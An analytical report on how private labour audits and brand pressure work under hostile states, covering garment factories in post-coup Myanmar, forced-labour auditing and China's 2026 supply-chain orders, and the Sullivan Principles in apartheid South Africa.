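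The petition named the union's leader, and the ministry that received it belonged to the government that had outlawed unions. India Today describes all 26 as union members, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar garment worker allegations tracker* counts 16. Either way, everyone else in the factory could see what had happened to the people who led the walkout. Still, the suppression was incomplete, since the factory evidently had a working union 20 months after the coup.

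When a complaint reaches a brand, its own staff usually investigate. H&M said in 2023 that its local team was following up every allegation that the Resource Centre had linked to its suppliers, and would fix problems where needed. TRT World's *Myanmar junta under scanner over 'labour abuse' in garment factories*, a Reuters report, adds that brands had expanded their field offices to inspect factories themselves instead of relying on outside auditors. Bestseller, a Danish company, went from three staff in the country to eleven, and Primark doubled its team even as it prepared to leave.

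Whether extra inspectors can replace complaints depends on why inspectors miss things. In the invented figures used earlier for the compliance condition, inspections alone caught a breach with probability 0.2, and complaints raised that to 0.6. Four independent rounds of inspection would almost make up the difference, because 1 − 0.8⁴ is about 0.59. Bestseller's increase was nearly fourfold, but the calculation assumes that each round has a fresh chance of finding the problem. If every inspector misses it because workers are afraid to describe it, the fourth visit adds almost nothing. More staff will probably help more with finding blocked exits and false payrolls than with finding harassment or retaliation against union members.

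### What the tracker can count

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's tracker is the main public record of workers' allegations since the coup. The Centre gathers cases from union leaders and from international and local media, then tries to verify them by asking brands and interviewing workers. It launched the tracker in July 2022 and included cases going back to 2021, according to its *Falling out of fashion*. Wage cuts and wage theft were the most common allegations in early 2023, followed by unfair dismissal, inhumane work rates and forced overtime.

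The total was 401 cases at the end of November 2023 and 665 at the end of October 2024. The last two rows of this table come from subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones, so a case that the organisation added late may appear in the wrong period.

| Period | New allegations | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to February 2022 | 56 | about 5 |
| February 2022 to February 2023 | 156 | 13 |
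| February to November 2023 | 189 | about 20 |
| December 2023 to October 2024 | 264 | 24 |

The jump between the first two years is probably exaggerated, because the organisation had to reconstruct the first year's figures afterwards. The later growth is harder to dismiss, and it does not simply reflect a bigger industry, since garment exports were falling and several large buyers were leaving at the time. Better contacts among workers could explain some of the growth.

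The totals don't show how common abuse was. One entry may cover a single dismissal, or unpaid overtime for a whole workforce. The cases up to early 2023 came from 124 factories, in an industry where more than 500 produce for big brands. The remaining factories may treat their workers well, or may have nobody willing to talk to a union leader or a journalist. For the same reasons, the 21 cases linked to Inditex's suppliers and the 20 linked to H&M's don't show which company's suppliers treated workers worse.

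Some caution about the source is also reasonable, because the Resource Centre and many of the union leaders who supply it with cases want brands to leave Myanmar. Reuters did not verify the findings independently. But when Reuters asked H&M about the cases, the company did not dispute them and said it faced increasing challenges in meeting its own standards.

### The argument over leaving

In August 2021, IndustriALL announced that it supported the Myanmar labour movement's call for comprehensive economic sanctions and for foreign companies to divest (IndustriALL, 2021). By January 2022, more than 160 unions and civil society groups had endorsed the call for brands to leave in Myanmar Military Never In Fashion's *International brands must act urgently and cease all production in Myanmar* (2022).

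Part of their case concerns human rights due diligence, the work a company does to find, prevent and answer for abuses in its supply chain. IndustriALL argues that this is impossible where workers have no freedom to organise. An assessment for the ETI largely supported this view. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New frameworks devised on how brands & retailers should responsibly exit* (2022) records that the consultancy Due Diligence Design carried out the assessment with support from Shift and Impactt, and that the ETI published it in September 2022. The assessment found credible evidence of forced labour and exploitation across the sector, and concluded that factories were not meeting the Base Code and that companies could not apply normal due diligence.

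This finding was probably unwelcome to the ETI, since some of its members bought clothes in Myanmar. It did not order them to leave. It later repeated that members were responsible for enhanced due diligence for as long as they kept buying there, whether or not they planned to leave. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Top fashion brands complicit in Myanmar military coup abuse* argues that enhanced due diligence is impossible too, and that brands must therefore make a responsible exit. The dispute is over whether companies can meet this responsibility in practice. The larger field teams are the best evidence that they can do some of it, though the teams haven't solved the problem of workers who are afraid to speak.

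The campaigners' other argument, made by Khaing, is that the foreign currency from garment exports buys weapons and jet fuel for the military. Social Europe's *Europe's Duty-Free Access Bankrolls Myanmar's Military Repression* (2026), an opinion article, describes how this could happen. The central bank controls foreign exchange, and in September 2024 it allowed up to 75% of the currency earned from trade, including garments, to go towards imports of fuel and palm oil. Garment exports came to $4.46 billion that year.

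That figure probably overstates what the military can take, because Myanmar's factories mostly sew imported cloth, and money spent on palm oil does not buy weapons. The argument is still a serious problem for brands that stay. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clothing brands continuing operations in Myanmar accused of taking advantage*, one brand defended itself by saying that none of its suppliers' factories had links to the regime. But a factory with no military shareholder still earns dollars that pass through a banking system the military controls.

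### The argument for staying

The European Union took the opposite view. It encouraged companies to keep buying from an industry that employs many people, and it funded the MADE project, which worked on labour conditions with the brands and suppliers that remained. Karina Ufert, head of the European Chamber of Commerce in Myanmar, told Reuters that companies gain leverage by discussing wages and conditions with local labour groups and unions, and that it is hard to see how they can influence conditions after leaving. Vicky Bowman, a former British ambassador who directed the Myanmar Centre for Responsible Business, said the brands under most pressure to leave were also the most likely to provide stable jobs.

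Ufert's argument has an obvious weakness, since it relies on unions that the military had outlawed. Bowman makes the stronger argument that conditions could easily get worse if a brand with eleven local staff gives up its factories and a buyer with no local staff takes over the orders.

Leaving a whole country also differs from enforcing a code. The threat of lost orders makes a factory comply only if it can keep the orders by behaving well. A brand that leaves Myanmar drops good and bad employers alike, so its departure gives neither a reason to unlock an exit. The campaigners would probably accept this, because their declared aim was to weaken the dictatorship and force it to step down. They expected workers to regain their rights after that, not through pressure on individual factories.

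It is hard to say who should decide for people who may lose their jobs. On the risk of job losses, Khaing said that workers were already starving while they worked, and she put pay at one factory at $1.23 for a ten-hour day. Unions and civil society groups have the best claim to speak for garment workers, and many of them asked brands to leave. But the military had made it nearly impossible for those organisations to consult their members openly, so nobody can say with much confidence how many workers agreed.

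### The ILO inquiry and Article 33

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. Its strongest inquiry procedure is a Commission of Inquiry. *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023), the report of one such commission, examines whether Myanmar was observing its treaty obligations on freedom of association and forced labour. The Irrawaddy's summary of the report lists killings, arbitrary arrests, sham trials and torture of trade unionists since the coup, as well as surveillance and forced exile. The surveillance directly affects private inspections, because a worker deciding whether to talk to a brand's investigator cannot know who else will hear about it.

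The ILO's commission of inquiry urged the military authorities to end violence against trade unionists, release those in detention and drop the charges, according to ITUC's *ILO Commission of Inquiry demands end to union repression and forced labour*. The authorities did not comply. Just Style explains that Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the governing body recommend measures to the annual conference when a state disregards a commission's recommendations.

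The conference adopted a resolution on Myanmar by consensus on 5 June 2025. ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) notes that this was only the third time the ILO had used Article 33. The resolution calls on governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the junta and end anything that helps it continue the abuses. According to Fortify Rights' *ILO Member States* (2025), the resolution also urges them to stop supplying military equipment, jet fuel and finance, and asks states not to send refugees back to danger. The review covers brands' supply chains, but the resolution does not ban companies from buying clothes made in Myanmar, and the ILO cannot fine those that do.

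Myanmar's labour ministry replied the next day. Eleven Media's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) reports that the ministry called the decision politically motivated and said no business would be affected. The ministry also worried that the measures could worsen the country's economic and labour conditions, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. The prediction has partly held up, since Myanmar's clothes still had duty-free access to the EU in March 2026, when Social Europe's article argued against it. The EU imported about €2.8 billion worth of textiles and clothing from Myanmar in 2024.

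### Who left, and conditions in 2026

Primark and Marks & Spencer announced their departures in 2022, and Inditex followed in 2023. H&M announced a phase-out later that year. Bestseller was among the brands still buying in 2023. Head Topics' *แบรนด์โลกถอนตัวพม่าถล่มทลาย 4 รายล่าสุดสะท้อนวิกฤตเศรษฐกิจ*, a summary of a Thai press report from November 2026, relays a count by the organisation Myanmar Peace Monitor of nearly 40 foreign companies that have left since the coup, including 12 global garment brands. The count is second-hand and does not separate companies that left over workers' rights from those that left for other reasons. There were many other reasons to leave, including power cuts, labour shortages, currency controls and restrictions on imported materials.

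The military began a phased election on 28 December 2025, initially in 102 townships. Modaes' *Myanmar* (2026) reports that the main pro-democracy parties were banned or excluded. An amnesty in January covered 6,186 prisoners, though it was unclear whether any were political detainees. JPNN's *William Yani Ungkap Praktik Kerja Paksa Myanmar di Sidang ILO Jenewa* reports that an Indonesian workers' delegate said at the ILO's conference in June 2026 that forced labour and forced recruitment were continuing.

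No study has compared factories that lost their Western buyers with similar factories that kept them. The tracker cannot be used for this comparison, because journalists and campaigners pay less attention to a factory once it stops supplying a famous brand. Abuses there could increase even as the factory's entries in the tracker fall to zero.

H&M's phase-out gives some idea of how a brand's departure affects workers. In 2026 Prothom Alo, drawing on The Irrawaddy, reported that the Chinese manufacturer Teng Hui had decided to close a Yangon factory after 13 years because H&M was cutting its orders. More than 3,000 people were to lose their jobs. By then, garment workers in Myanmar were earning about 10,000 kyat a day, less than three dollars.

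H&M withdrew over about three years, which gave suppliers far more warning than a sudden cancellation would have. Khaing had asked departing brands to make sure workers received what they were owed and knew when their factory would close. Myanmar's law requires 30 days' notice and compensation based on length of service. A Teng Hui manager said the company would pay according to workers' contracts and years of service, but declined to give details. Workers who think the company has underpaid them can petition the same labour ministry that the Pou Chen strikers turned to.

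## China: labour audits and the law on supply-chain information

Foreign brands could still send inspectors into Myanmar's factories after the coup, although many workers no longer dared to talk to them. Several large auditing organisations stopped going to Xinjiang, a cotton-growing region in north-west China, in 2020 because workers there had so much to fear. The next year the Chinese authorities closed an American auditor's local partner in Shenzhen, at the other end of the country. In 2026 the Chinese government issued two orders that affect how foreign companies can check on their Chinese suppliers. That year it also forbade anyone in China to deal with the American auditor or with the industry alliance behind a large share of the country's supplier audits.

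Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) told audit firms that the government had detained more than a million members of these groups in camps without trial, and that it imposed forced labour inside and outside the camps. Zenz researches China's minority policies, and Nova runs the Worker Rights Consortium. The Chinese government denies the accusations. It says the minorities benefit from vocational education and poverty relief, according to Axios' *State Dept. fears Chinese threats to labor auditors*.

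### What an audit needs to find forced labour

Forced labour is harder for an auditor to see than a blocked fire exit, because workers who are not free to leave do the same work as those who are. The auditor has to find out how workers came to the factory and what would happen if they quit. Human Rights Watch says that in the usual social audit, auditors read the managers' documents and interview workers at the factory, so managers know who spoke.

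*Crisis of Confidence* (Coca, 2022) describes an audit that succeeded. Before the pandemic, the consultant Kate Larsen received a tip about forced labour at a factory in Guangdong, roughly 2,000 miles from Xinjiang. Her team arrived unannounced, with interpreters for the workers' languages and auditors who knew the signs of forced labour. Several of the factory's customers took part. The team found about 100 Uyghurs among 5,000 workers. The Uyghurs could not leave the premises, and the factory locked their dormitory at night, while their Han Chinese colleagues could live elsewhere.

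A surprise visit leaves managers no time to coach workers or move them out of sight, and a private interview keeps managers from learning who said what. The interpreter must be independent because one who works for the factory can soften an answer or report it to managers. Afterwards, the auditor must be able to pass the findings to the buyers without exposing the workers.

Surveillance in Xinjiang undermined all four. An experienced auditor who had refused to work there told Human Rights Watch that the authorities tracked his movements and used facial recognition, so a visit was unlikely to surprise the police even if it surprised the factory manager. He also said they monitored every email he read or sent, which made it unsafe to report what a worker had told him. Private interviews were of little use because, as Zenz and Nova argue, anyone who contradicted the official account could expect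 internment. A Uyghur interpreter living in the region would presumably have run the same risk by translating an accusation faithfully.

Documents could not make up for the missing testimony, because even a genuine contract and payroll might not show how a worker had been recruited. Zenz and Nova point out that the state recruited minority workers for factories, so an employer might not know which of them had been pressured, and one who did know could not freely admit it either.

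### Two factories that passed

Hetian Taida, a clothing manufacturer, ran one factory inside an internment camp and another just outside it that employed released detainees. Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), a certification body, gave the second factory a gold certificate, and the inspection company SGS also found it free of forced labour. When the Worker Rights Consortium asked WRAP how it had made sure workers could speak freely, WRAP replied that it had taken no special measures because the factory was not in a detention facility. Costco, which bought hundreds of thousands of baby pyjamas from Hetian Taida, says it relied on an audit when it placed the order. The United States later banned imports from both factories.

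The yarn maker Huafu commissioned its own audit after journalists reported forced labour at its mill in Aksu and brands began to distance themselves from the company. The inspection company Bureau Veritas found no forced labour. Yet Huafu's training manager had told Chinese media that the government was sending workers to the company, and a report by the local propaganda bureau described how the prefecture trained Uyghurs before sending them there. An auditor should have asked about this first, although it doesn't prove that the workers came unwillingly.

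Zenz and Nova chose these cases to persuade auditors to leave, so the cases don't show how often audits in Xinjiang went wrong. But they make it hard to argue that the auditors had found a way around the surveillance.

### When an audit is worse than none

Zenz and Nova's main argument is that such audits do harm, because a clean report can prolong abuses that buyers would otherwise have stopped. Some invented figures help to test this. Suppose that 30% of the factories in a region use forced labour, and that a sound audit detects 60% of them and never accuses an innocent one. The chance that a factory which passes is still using forced labour is then

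**(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%**

If frightened workers reduce the detection rate to 2%, the chance becomes

**(0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7) ≈ 30%**

The second audit has given the buyer almost no information. If the buyer knows this, it has only wasted money. But a buyer that mistakes the second audit for the first will think the risk has halved. If it accepts a risk of at most 20%, it will now place an order that it would have refused without any audit.

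The argument therefore depends on buyers relying on the reports, and there is some evidence that they do. Costco said that it did. The Better Cotton Initiative, a non-profit that licenses cotton farmers who meet its environmental and labour standards, used the Huafu audit to justify keeping the company as a partner. Coca looked at the responses to a 2020 report that linked 83 companies to transfers of Uyghur workers. Of the 17 non-Chinese companies whose statements he could readily find, 10 cited audits as proof that they did not buy from the factories in question. Some of these companies may have believed the audits less than they claimed, but the orders would have continued either way.

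An audit that finds abuse can be useful even where a clean report would be worthless. Larsen's team didn't depend entirely on what workers dared to say, because a dormitory locked from outside is physical evidence. If auditors had boycotted the whole country, perhaps nobody would have found those 100 people. But her team had a tip to follow and conditions that have since become rarer. Larsen guesses that about 80% of audits are done poorly. Coca also cites a 2021 study in which nearly 55% of the Chinese audits examined relied on unreliable or falsified information. India's rate was slightly higher, so police surveillance cannot be the only cause.

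Auditors could also keep working and state plainly what they cannot detect, as Human Rights Watch recommends. The audit company ELEVATE did this in 2019, acknowledging that social audits are not designed to capture forced labour or harassment. In its phone surveys in Bangladesh, 30% of workers said they had seen or experienced sexual harassment, while 0.18% of its audits there reported inhumane treatment of any kind. One percentage is of workers and the other of audits, but harassment that common must have been present in more than one factory in 500.

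Auditors could remove most of the false assurance by stating honestly what they could not check. Such audits would be hard to sell, because a factory that pays for an audit to keep its customers has little use for a report that the auditor could not tell whether labour was forced. The case for refusing to audit for forced labour in Xinjiang is therefore convincing. It is much weaker for fire exits and chemical stores, which an inspector can check without asking anyone a dangerous question.

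### The auditors leave Xinjiang

In January 2020 the Worker Rights Consortium asked Better Cotton how its auditors let Uyghur workers speak without fear, and Better Cotton said it knew of no specific methods. In March it suspended its auditing and licensing in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China’s “Untenable Operating Environment” for Business in Xinjiang* lists five organisations that said in September they would no longer check supply chains there: Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, RINA, Sumerra and WRAP. Two of them had passed the factories described above. Better Cotton ended all its activities in the region in October.

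The auditors stopped working in Xinjiang because they could no longer do the work credibly, not because the government expelled them. The private regime there therefore ended formally as well as in practice, and left no misleading certificates. But the auditors continued to work in the rest of China, which, as Coca points out, implied that the problem was confined to Xinjiang. The factory in Guangdong is evidence that the problem extended beyond the region.

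Other sources of information were disappearing at the same time. China permits only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so complaints had often reached foreign buyers through labour groups and journalists. In 2009, the Worker Rights Consortium acted on complaints from a shoe factory in Guangdong and worked with the factory's customers to win back pay and reinstatement for workers. Investigators from China Labor Watch, a New York group, found child labour in factories that auditors had passed. The Worker Rights Consortium has since stopped field investigations in China. The Fair Wear Foundation, which audited factories for European brands, left after a 2017 law restricted foreign non-profits. Labour groups in Hong Kong can no longer advise auditors as they once did. Commercial auditors now work largely without the outside groups that used to catch their mistakes.

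### The raid on Verité

Verité, an American non-profit, had worked on labour conditions in China since 1995. It had no operations in Xinjiang. In April 2021 security forces raided its affiliate in Shenzhen, and according to Axios the authorities interrogated at least seven people over several days. Wei, Xiao and Moss (2021), in *China Closes U.S. Auditor as Tensions Mount Over Forced Labor Allegations*, reported in August that the authorities had shut the affiliate down. Verité was a small firm by the standards of the industry, but Disney and Apple had hired it, and other auditors told Wei and colleagues that its investigations had a reputation for lending companies credibility. (Apple said it had used Verité in China only to a limited extent, and not for audits.)

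The government did not explain the raid, but state media attacked Verité's work. The Global Times article *How US auditor Verite fabricated a report on Xinjiang* (2021) was about a study of forced labour in the cotton industry. Better Cotton had invited Verité to join the study, which had a budget of $88,200. The newspaper found no trips to Xinjiang in the Shenzhen office's expense records, and an employee quoted under a pseudonym confirmed that the team had relied on online material. The newspaper also accused the head of the office of changing the final draft to fit Western allegations.

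It is quite believable that nobody travelled to Xinjiang, since workers there could not have spoken freely. A study based on second-hand material may be weak, but it is a fabrication only if it claims visits that never took place or invents its evidence. The employees spoke to a state newspaper a few months after the authorities had interrogated their colleagues, so their testimony deserves the same caution as a Uyghur worker's assurance to an auditor.

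For other auditors, the danger now extended beyond Xinjiang. Axios reported that a similar organisation feared for the safety of its Chinese staff.

### Import bans that need no inspection

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the United States adopted in December 2021, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involves forced labour. American customs officers can therefore detain goods on evidence of where they came from, even if auditors cannot get into the factories. The importer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were made without forced labour. The list had grown to 187 companies and organisations by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers*.

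Evidence of origin is available outside China. Laboratories can compare isotopes in cotton fibre, which vary with where the plant grew, and data companies can trace shipments through customs records. Two American firms, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, tested 822 cotton products from retailers and online shops in 2023 and 2024. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* reports that 19% contained traces of Xinjiang cotton. Of the positive samples labelled with a single origin, 57% named the United States. Laboratory tests can therefore expose a false label even if every document in the supply chain supports it.

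Global Times objects that such a test shows where cotton probably grew but nothing about recruitment, wages or conditions. This is true, and it is why American legislators relied on a presumption. But under that presumption, a Xinjiang employer who treats workers well faces the same ban as one who doesn't, unless an importer can prove the difference, and the auditors who might have supplied the proof have left. An official of the US-China Business Council complained that companies had to "prove a negative without the means to do so".

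The American law gives a factory in Xinjiang little reason to improve, because the factory will almost certainly lose its American business however it behaves. The departure of whole brands from Myanmar has the same effect on factories there. The law also cannot force a factory to unlock a dormitory. Testing cotton will not reveal that Uyghurs have been sent to a factory in Guangdong, where the cotton may be American, so somebody has to discover them and put the factory on the list.

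### Order 834 and the disagreement over Article 13

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 834 on 31 March 2026, and the government published it on 7 April with immediate effect. According to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), the order aims to prevent risks to supply chains and protect national security. Much of it deals with reserves and early warnings in critical industries. The justice ministry argued that China needed such a law because other countries had already passed laws to protect their own supply chains, and its account of other countries fairly describes recent trade policy in several of them.

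Article 13 matters most to auditors. It requires the authorities to act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws or rules while investigating supply chains or collecting information about them inside China, according to the translation that the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun published with its *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. Lawyers disagree about how much this changes.

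Zhong Lun's commentary calls the article a ban on unauthorised audits and a direct response to labour audits required by foreign laws. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) is more cautious about what the text means. It still recommends that, until the government clarifies the rule, companies assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese supplier, including questionnaires and forced-labour audits, could attract scrutiny.

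The American law firm Steptoe argues that Article 13 creates no new prohibition and that legitimate audits remain legal. In its view, the article refers to existing laws, chiefly those on personal information, data security, cybersecurity and espionage. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* also finds no new prohibition and suggests that the main target may be spying disguised as market research. But CMS cannot rule out that the wording also covers routine audit requests.

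The wording of Article 13 favours Steptoe and CMS's reading. An auditor has to break some other rule before the article applies, and the word "unauthorised" suggests a permit system that Zhong Lun's own translation does not contain. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks, because an auditor cannot easily know in advance whether the authorities will treat a list of a factory's suppliers as sensitive data. Steptoe expects suppliers to become more cautious and less willing to cooperate. If they turn auditors away for fear of the police, auditors will be able to inspect fewer factories even if nobody is prosecuted.

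### Article 15 and the penalty for dropping a supplier

Article 15 concerns what buyers do after an audit. It lets the government investigate a foreign company that violates "normal market transaction principles", interrupts normal dealings with Chinese partners or discriminates against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. The government can then stop the company from trading with China, investing there or doing business with anyone in the country. Morgan Lewis notes that the government need not prove the company intended harm. Article 16 obliges everyone in China, including the company's own local managers, to carry out these measures. Managers who refuse risk travel bans.

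Beijing had already punished a buyer in this way. In September 2024 the commerce ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, over alleged discrimination against products from Xinjiang. In February 2025 it put PVH on its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist that predates Order 834, for interrupting normal transactions and discriminating against Chinese companies. The ministry's complaint has some merit. A supplier that has never used forced labour can lose a customer just because of where its cotton comes from, and many governments would object if foreign companies treated their exporters this way.

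The threat also changes what buyers tell their suppliers. Steptoe warns that a company may become a target if it cites foreign sanctions or another politically sensitive reason for ending a contract, and that it could avoid this by citing other business reasons. Morgan Lewis advises companies to document a commercial reason that doesn't depend on foreign regulation. This is sensible legal advice, but private enforcement works only if factories know why they are being punished. If a factory is told it lost orders over price, neither it nor its neighbours have a reason to change how they treat their workers.

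### Order 835 and foreign investigations

State Council Order No. 835, published on the same day, is about foreign governments that apply their laws inside China. According to Steptoe, the justice ministry leads the decision on which foreign measures are improper, and the government can then forbid people and companies to help carry them out. It can also place foreign organisations that promote such measures on a Malicious Entity List. Penalties include entry bans and frozen assets. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue. Zhong Lun mentions a Chinese company that had already won more than 80 million yuan in a Nanjing court from a foreign partner that stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

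The ministry first used the order on 15 May 2026. AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* reports that the ministry told Chinese entities not to assist an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a manufacturer of security scanners. It objected that the EU was demanding extensive and unnecessary information from inside China, while the European Commission called its requests standard. On 19 August the ministry gave the same instruction about an investigation into the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy. According to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), Beijing complained that the EU had asked banks in China for details unrelated to the case.

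Neither case involved labour, and subsidies are much more a matter between governments than working conditions are. But forced-labour laws also lead to requests for information from inside China. If the ministry made the same finding about one of them, a Chinese supplier could break Chinese law by answering its customer's questionnaire. Without the answer, the customer might lose its goods at the border.

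### The countermeasures of August 2026

China acted most directly against private auditing under an older statute, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. On 31 July 2026 the United States added 43 names to its forced-labour list. On 5 August China's commerce ministry prohibited everyone in China from doing business or cooperating with six American organisations, which it accused of assisting US sanctions over Xinjiang. Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) names them as Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, the data company Altana, the advocacy group Human Rights in China, Verité and the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA).

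*Auditing The Auditors*, by Steptoe's lawyers on Mondaq, explains why the ban affects the six organisations so differently. The RBA and Verité need factories in China to let them in, so the ban excludes them completely. Altana builds its maps from shipping and customs records in other countries, so it needs no permission from anyone in China. The same is true of a foreign laboratory that tests a Chinese AI model it has downloaded. The ban therefore does the most harm to organisations that could inspect working conditions, and the least to those that can only trace where goods have been.

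Beijing's accusation had some basis. US customs had chosen Altana's platform for a pilot programme in 2025, and Applied DNA had a subcontract in a cotton-tracing project that the US labour department funded. Private checks that began as a service to buyers had become evidence for a foreign government's import bans. Foreign law gave the auditors' findings more force, but it also gave the host state a stronger reason to stop the auditors' work. However, the order does not describe a particular audit, test or report by any of the six.

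The RBA is the largest loss. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) explains that companies conduct a substantial share of their supplier checks in China through the RBA, including checks on corruption and the environment. In April, Steptoe suggested that reviews based on widely accepted international standards would generally carry less risk. The RBA's listing four months later suggests that a programme's broad scope offers little protection once the government associates the organisation running it with sanctions.

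No investigation under Order 834 had become public by early December. In June the commerce ministry issued detailed procedures that allow affected companies to request an investigation, as Mondaq's *China’s Mechanism For Industrial And Supply Chain Resilience And Security* explains. On 30 November three US agencies warned American companies that the order could penalise audits and searches for suppliers outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) points out, however, that the order's text encourages diverse sources of supply. The commerce ministry replied that the measures did not target any particular country.

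The American warning may also have had a diplomatic purpose. A former Trump administration official told The Straits Times (*US issues advisory saying China is riskier for business*) that Washington wanted leverage in its dispute with China over critical minerals. The Treasury and Commerce departments did not sign the warning. But it was accurate about the use of Order 835. *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), Tulsa Today's reprint of the agencies' announcement, cites the May and August cases but no enforcement of Order 834.

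The August ban affects factories more immediately than either order. It does not freeze the six organisations' assets or stop their staff from entering China, but it does not define "cooperation", and the ministry had issued no guidance when lawyers first analysed it. A Chinese factory can no longer safely ask the RBA for an audit, even if it only wants to prove to a customer that its wastewater is clean.

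## South Africa: the Sullivan Principles under apartheid

Apartheid, the system of legal segregation and white rule that lasted from 1948 to 1994, required South African employers to separate workers by race. From 1977 a growing number of American companies publicly promised to stop doing so, under a voluntary code called the Sullivan Principles. The government mostly let them, even though the code conflicted with its laws, whereas China's government acted against labour auditors whose work was mostly compatible with Chinese labour law.

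### A code for shareholders

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. At his first shareholder meeting as a director, he spoke in favour of a bishop's proposal that the company leave South Africa, but it won only 1.29% of the votes. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) describes how he moved from supporting withdrawal towards supporting reform, partly because American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged him to on his 1975 visit to South Africa.

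Twelve companies, including General Motors, IBM and Ford, signed Sullivan's code on 1 March 1977. *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), published by Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte, reproduces the original text, which has six points. Signatories would desegregate their canteens, toilets and workplaces, treat all employees fairly and pay them equally for comparable work. They would also train black and other non-white employees for skilled and office jobs, promote more of them to management, and help with housing, schools and health care outside work. The companies had insisted that the code not contradict South African law. Möckel notes in *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)* that the text mentions neither apartheid nor rights.

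The pressure on companies to follow the code came from American investors. In June 1976 police fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. American students then demanded that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard and others chose "selective investment" instead, keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and Sullivan's code was the only measure available. The Harvard Crimson's *Text of the Corporation Statement* reproduces a university committee's advice that any company staying in South Africa should carry out the principles even at some cost to its profits.

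### How companies earned their grades

Sullivan asked Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, to measure the signatories' progress. The companies wanted one combined report, but universities deciding which shares to sell needed results for each company, so the firm began publishing individual grades. The signatories paid about $18,000 a month for this. By 1986 each owed an annual fee of $1,200 to $8,400, depending on its worldwide sales, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles*.

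Local managers filled in a questionnaire and sent it to Arthur D. Little in Massachusetts. Company auditors had to confirm some of the answers, such as payroll figures, but Arthur D. Little did no research of its own and never asked workers or unions whether the rest was true. Seidman found that only the figures for spending on community projects were based entirely on verified data. Managers noticed that this spending raised their grades, and at many companies their bonuses depended on the grade. The signatories spent more than $15 million on schools, clinics, training and similar projects between 1977 and June 1985, but nobody assessed whether the projects worked.

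A company's grade could be a poor guide to how it treated unions. BorgWarner, a car parts manufacturer, agreed in 1980 to negotiate with an independent union, which soon more than doubled the monthly minimum wage at its plant. That October BorgWarner received a failing grade. Colgate-Palmolive had the highest grade while refusing even to meet the union its workers had chosen. BorgWarner may have deserved to fail on training or promotion, but Colgate did not deserve full marks. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), an archival study of the code in South African workplaces, found that 31 companies were in the top category in 1982. Only nine American companies had signed recognition agreements with unions representing black workers in the three years since the government began reforming its labour law.

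Membership grew quickly at first. Möckel counts 130 signatories by 1982, so roughly a quarter of them were in the top category that year. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a critique from the right, reports that the programme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983. Some had refused to pay what they called "low-grade blackmail", and others could not justify the paperwork, which cost some companies more than $100,000. By 1985, 112 of some 250 American companies in the country were signatories. The programme evidently expelled members who would not report, which is more than many voluntary regimes do, but it was much less strict about whether the other members' reports were true.

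### Where the code conflicted with the law

Despite the companies' condition, the first principle conflicted with South African law from the start. Section 51 of the Factories, Machinery and Building Works Act prescribed separate facilities for different races. "Job reservation" rules limited the promotion of black workers by keeping certain skilled jobs for white workers. The law also excluded black Africans from its definition of an employee, so they could not join a registered union or use the official bargaining system, and they could not legally strike.

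The 1977 code did not require companies to ignore job reservation or recognise black unions, so it avoided those two conflicts. It also did not address the pass laws, which restricted where black Africans could live and work. Equal pay was more a practical problem than a legal one, because a company could pay the same rate for the same job and still keep black workers out of the better jobs.

In a later "amplification", Sullivan went further and asked signatories to support the abolition of job reservation and to acknowledge black workers' right to form unions or have existing unions represent them. The sources disagree about the date. Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte gives 1978 and *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* gives 1979, while the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* puts the demand for union recognition in 1984. The date matters because in May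 1979 a government commission under the law professor Nic Wiehahn recommended letting black workers join registered unions, and parliament changed the law that October. The code therefore preceded the state's move on unions if the amplification dates from 1978, but followed it if the amplification dates from 1979. Some documentary evidence supports 1979, since *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* takes the wording from Arthur D. Little's report of October 1979, although that report could have been repeating an older text.

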